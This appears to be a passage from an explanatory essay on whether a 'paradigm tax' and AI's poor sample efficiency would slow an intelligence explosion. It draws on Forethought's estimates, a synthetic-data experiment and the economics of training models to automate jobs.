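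Forethought identifies a "paradigm tax" as the main obstacle. Language models are competent with transformers because they were trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. When AI systems invent a replacement, no such writing will exist, and a single paper on the new method won't be enough for a learner that needs thousands of examples. AI systems that had matched human researchers might therefore fall behind when the method changes. To catch up, they would have to write a large and varied body of training material, or improve how they learn.

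In their experiment, Zitong Yang and colleagues used 350 tokens of generated text for each original token. At that rate, a 20,000-token technical paper would need 7 million tokens of explanation and examples, a trivial amount for a large company. But their model only had to answer questions about what it had read. A researcher also needs to know when a method will fail and which variation to try next, and nobody has shown that any amount of generated text can teach this.

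Forethought expects the tax to slow each step of the explosion without stopping progress from accelerating. If AI would have taken four months to go from human level to somewhat beyond it, and one more month to reach superintelligence, then with the tax the first step might take six months and the second a month and a half, which is still much faster than the first. Forethought applies the same reasoning to the need for AI systems to create training data better than human experts can supply. It would be surprised if these problems together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

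This works only if the tax is about the same at every step and the systems can get past the first one, and neither is certain. A small change to the transformer leaves most of the existing writing useful, while an algorithm that works like the cortex might make nearly all of it useless. The tax would then be highest on the discoveries that could close the gap with people. Forethought recognises that companies might avoid promising methods for this reason, which would keep automated researchers close to what is already known. It suggests improving sample efficiency as one way to deal with the tax, but that is what the researchers are already trying to discover how to do.

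A reader of the article raised a related doubt about research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. People learn it from a limited number of projects and have to update it as their field changes. The reader thought there was a good chance that progress can't accelerate much on a fixed stock of chips until AI has roughly human sample efficiency, because AI systems' taste would go out of date faster than they could relearn it. If so, the discovery of algorithms that efficient would have to come before the explosion, and people would have to do much more of the work.

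Forethought's best answer is that human researchers also lack long experience with a new method. AI systems could read everything written about it on the day it appeared, and thousands of copies could practise using it at once. That would help most where a program can quickly check the quality of the work. A new learning algorithm might be easy to judge on small tests, but some good ideas look poor until somebody scales them up, and research taste matters most for judging those ideas.

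Davidson expects the necessary new methods to arrive quickly, partly because humans show that they are possible, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. But knowing that a method is possible is a poor reason to expect it soon. Patel leaves the question open in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He complains that people either dismiss the idea of AI speeding up its own progress or assume "that God pops out the other end", and that few have worked out what very rapid progress would look like if it began with language models. His caution is reasonable, because no experiment has yet tested whether an AI system that needs a great deal of data to learn can invent one that needs far less.

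### Why inefficient training can still pay

AI companies can make a great deal of money without closing the gap in sample efficiency. Patel points out that nobody would train a human programmer who had to read every public program on the internet before becoming competent. The reading would take decades, and the programmer could work on only one project at a time afterward. By contrast, a company trains a model once and can run as many copies as it has chips for. If teaching the model a skill costs $50 million and customers use the skill 100 million times, training adds 50 cents to the cost of each use.

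A company has little reason to wait for a better learning algorithm before automating common tasks. Most software engineers, analysts and accountants do many of the same tasks as others in their profession, and developers can add those tasks to the training data one by one. Rapid automation of office work would therefore be weak evidence that models had begun to learn as people do.

The calculation is less favourable when few people need a skill or when the skill soon goes out of date. Paying hundreds of experts isn't worthwhile for a procedure that only one firm uses. AI research during an intelligence explosion has the second problem. Thousands of copies of a model could benefit from the training needed to learn a new technique, but the faster the field moved, the less time they would have to use it before another replaced it.

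Better sample efficiency would matter most for jobs outside the data centre. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job wore cameras and recorded their screens, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. If a new employee takes three years to learn the job, the recordings would be enough for an AI that needed up to 100 times as much experience, but far too little for one that needed 10,000 times as much. Developers could therefore automate many common jobs without closing the gap completely.

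An AI learning a role that only one person fills would have to follow that person around, and would need something close to human sample efficiency. Companies might also refuse to share recordings that reveal how they compete, though Forethought expects most to agree to deals that reserve the resulting AI for their own use. Critics reply that the useful data for most skills doesn't exist, because a learner has to practise and find out what works. A more efficient algorithm would need less practice, but it would still have to practise in the world and wait for patients to recover and buildings to go up.
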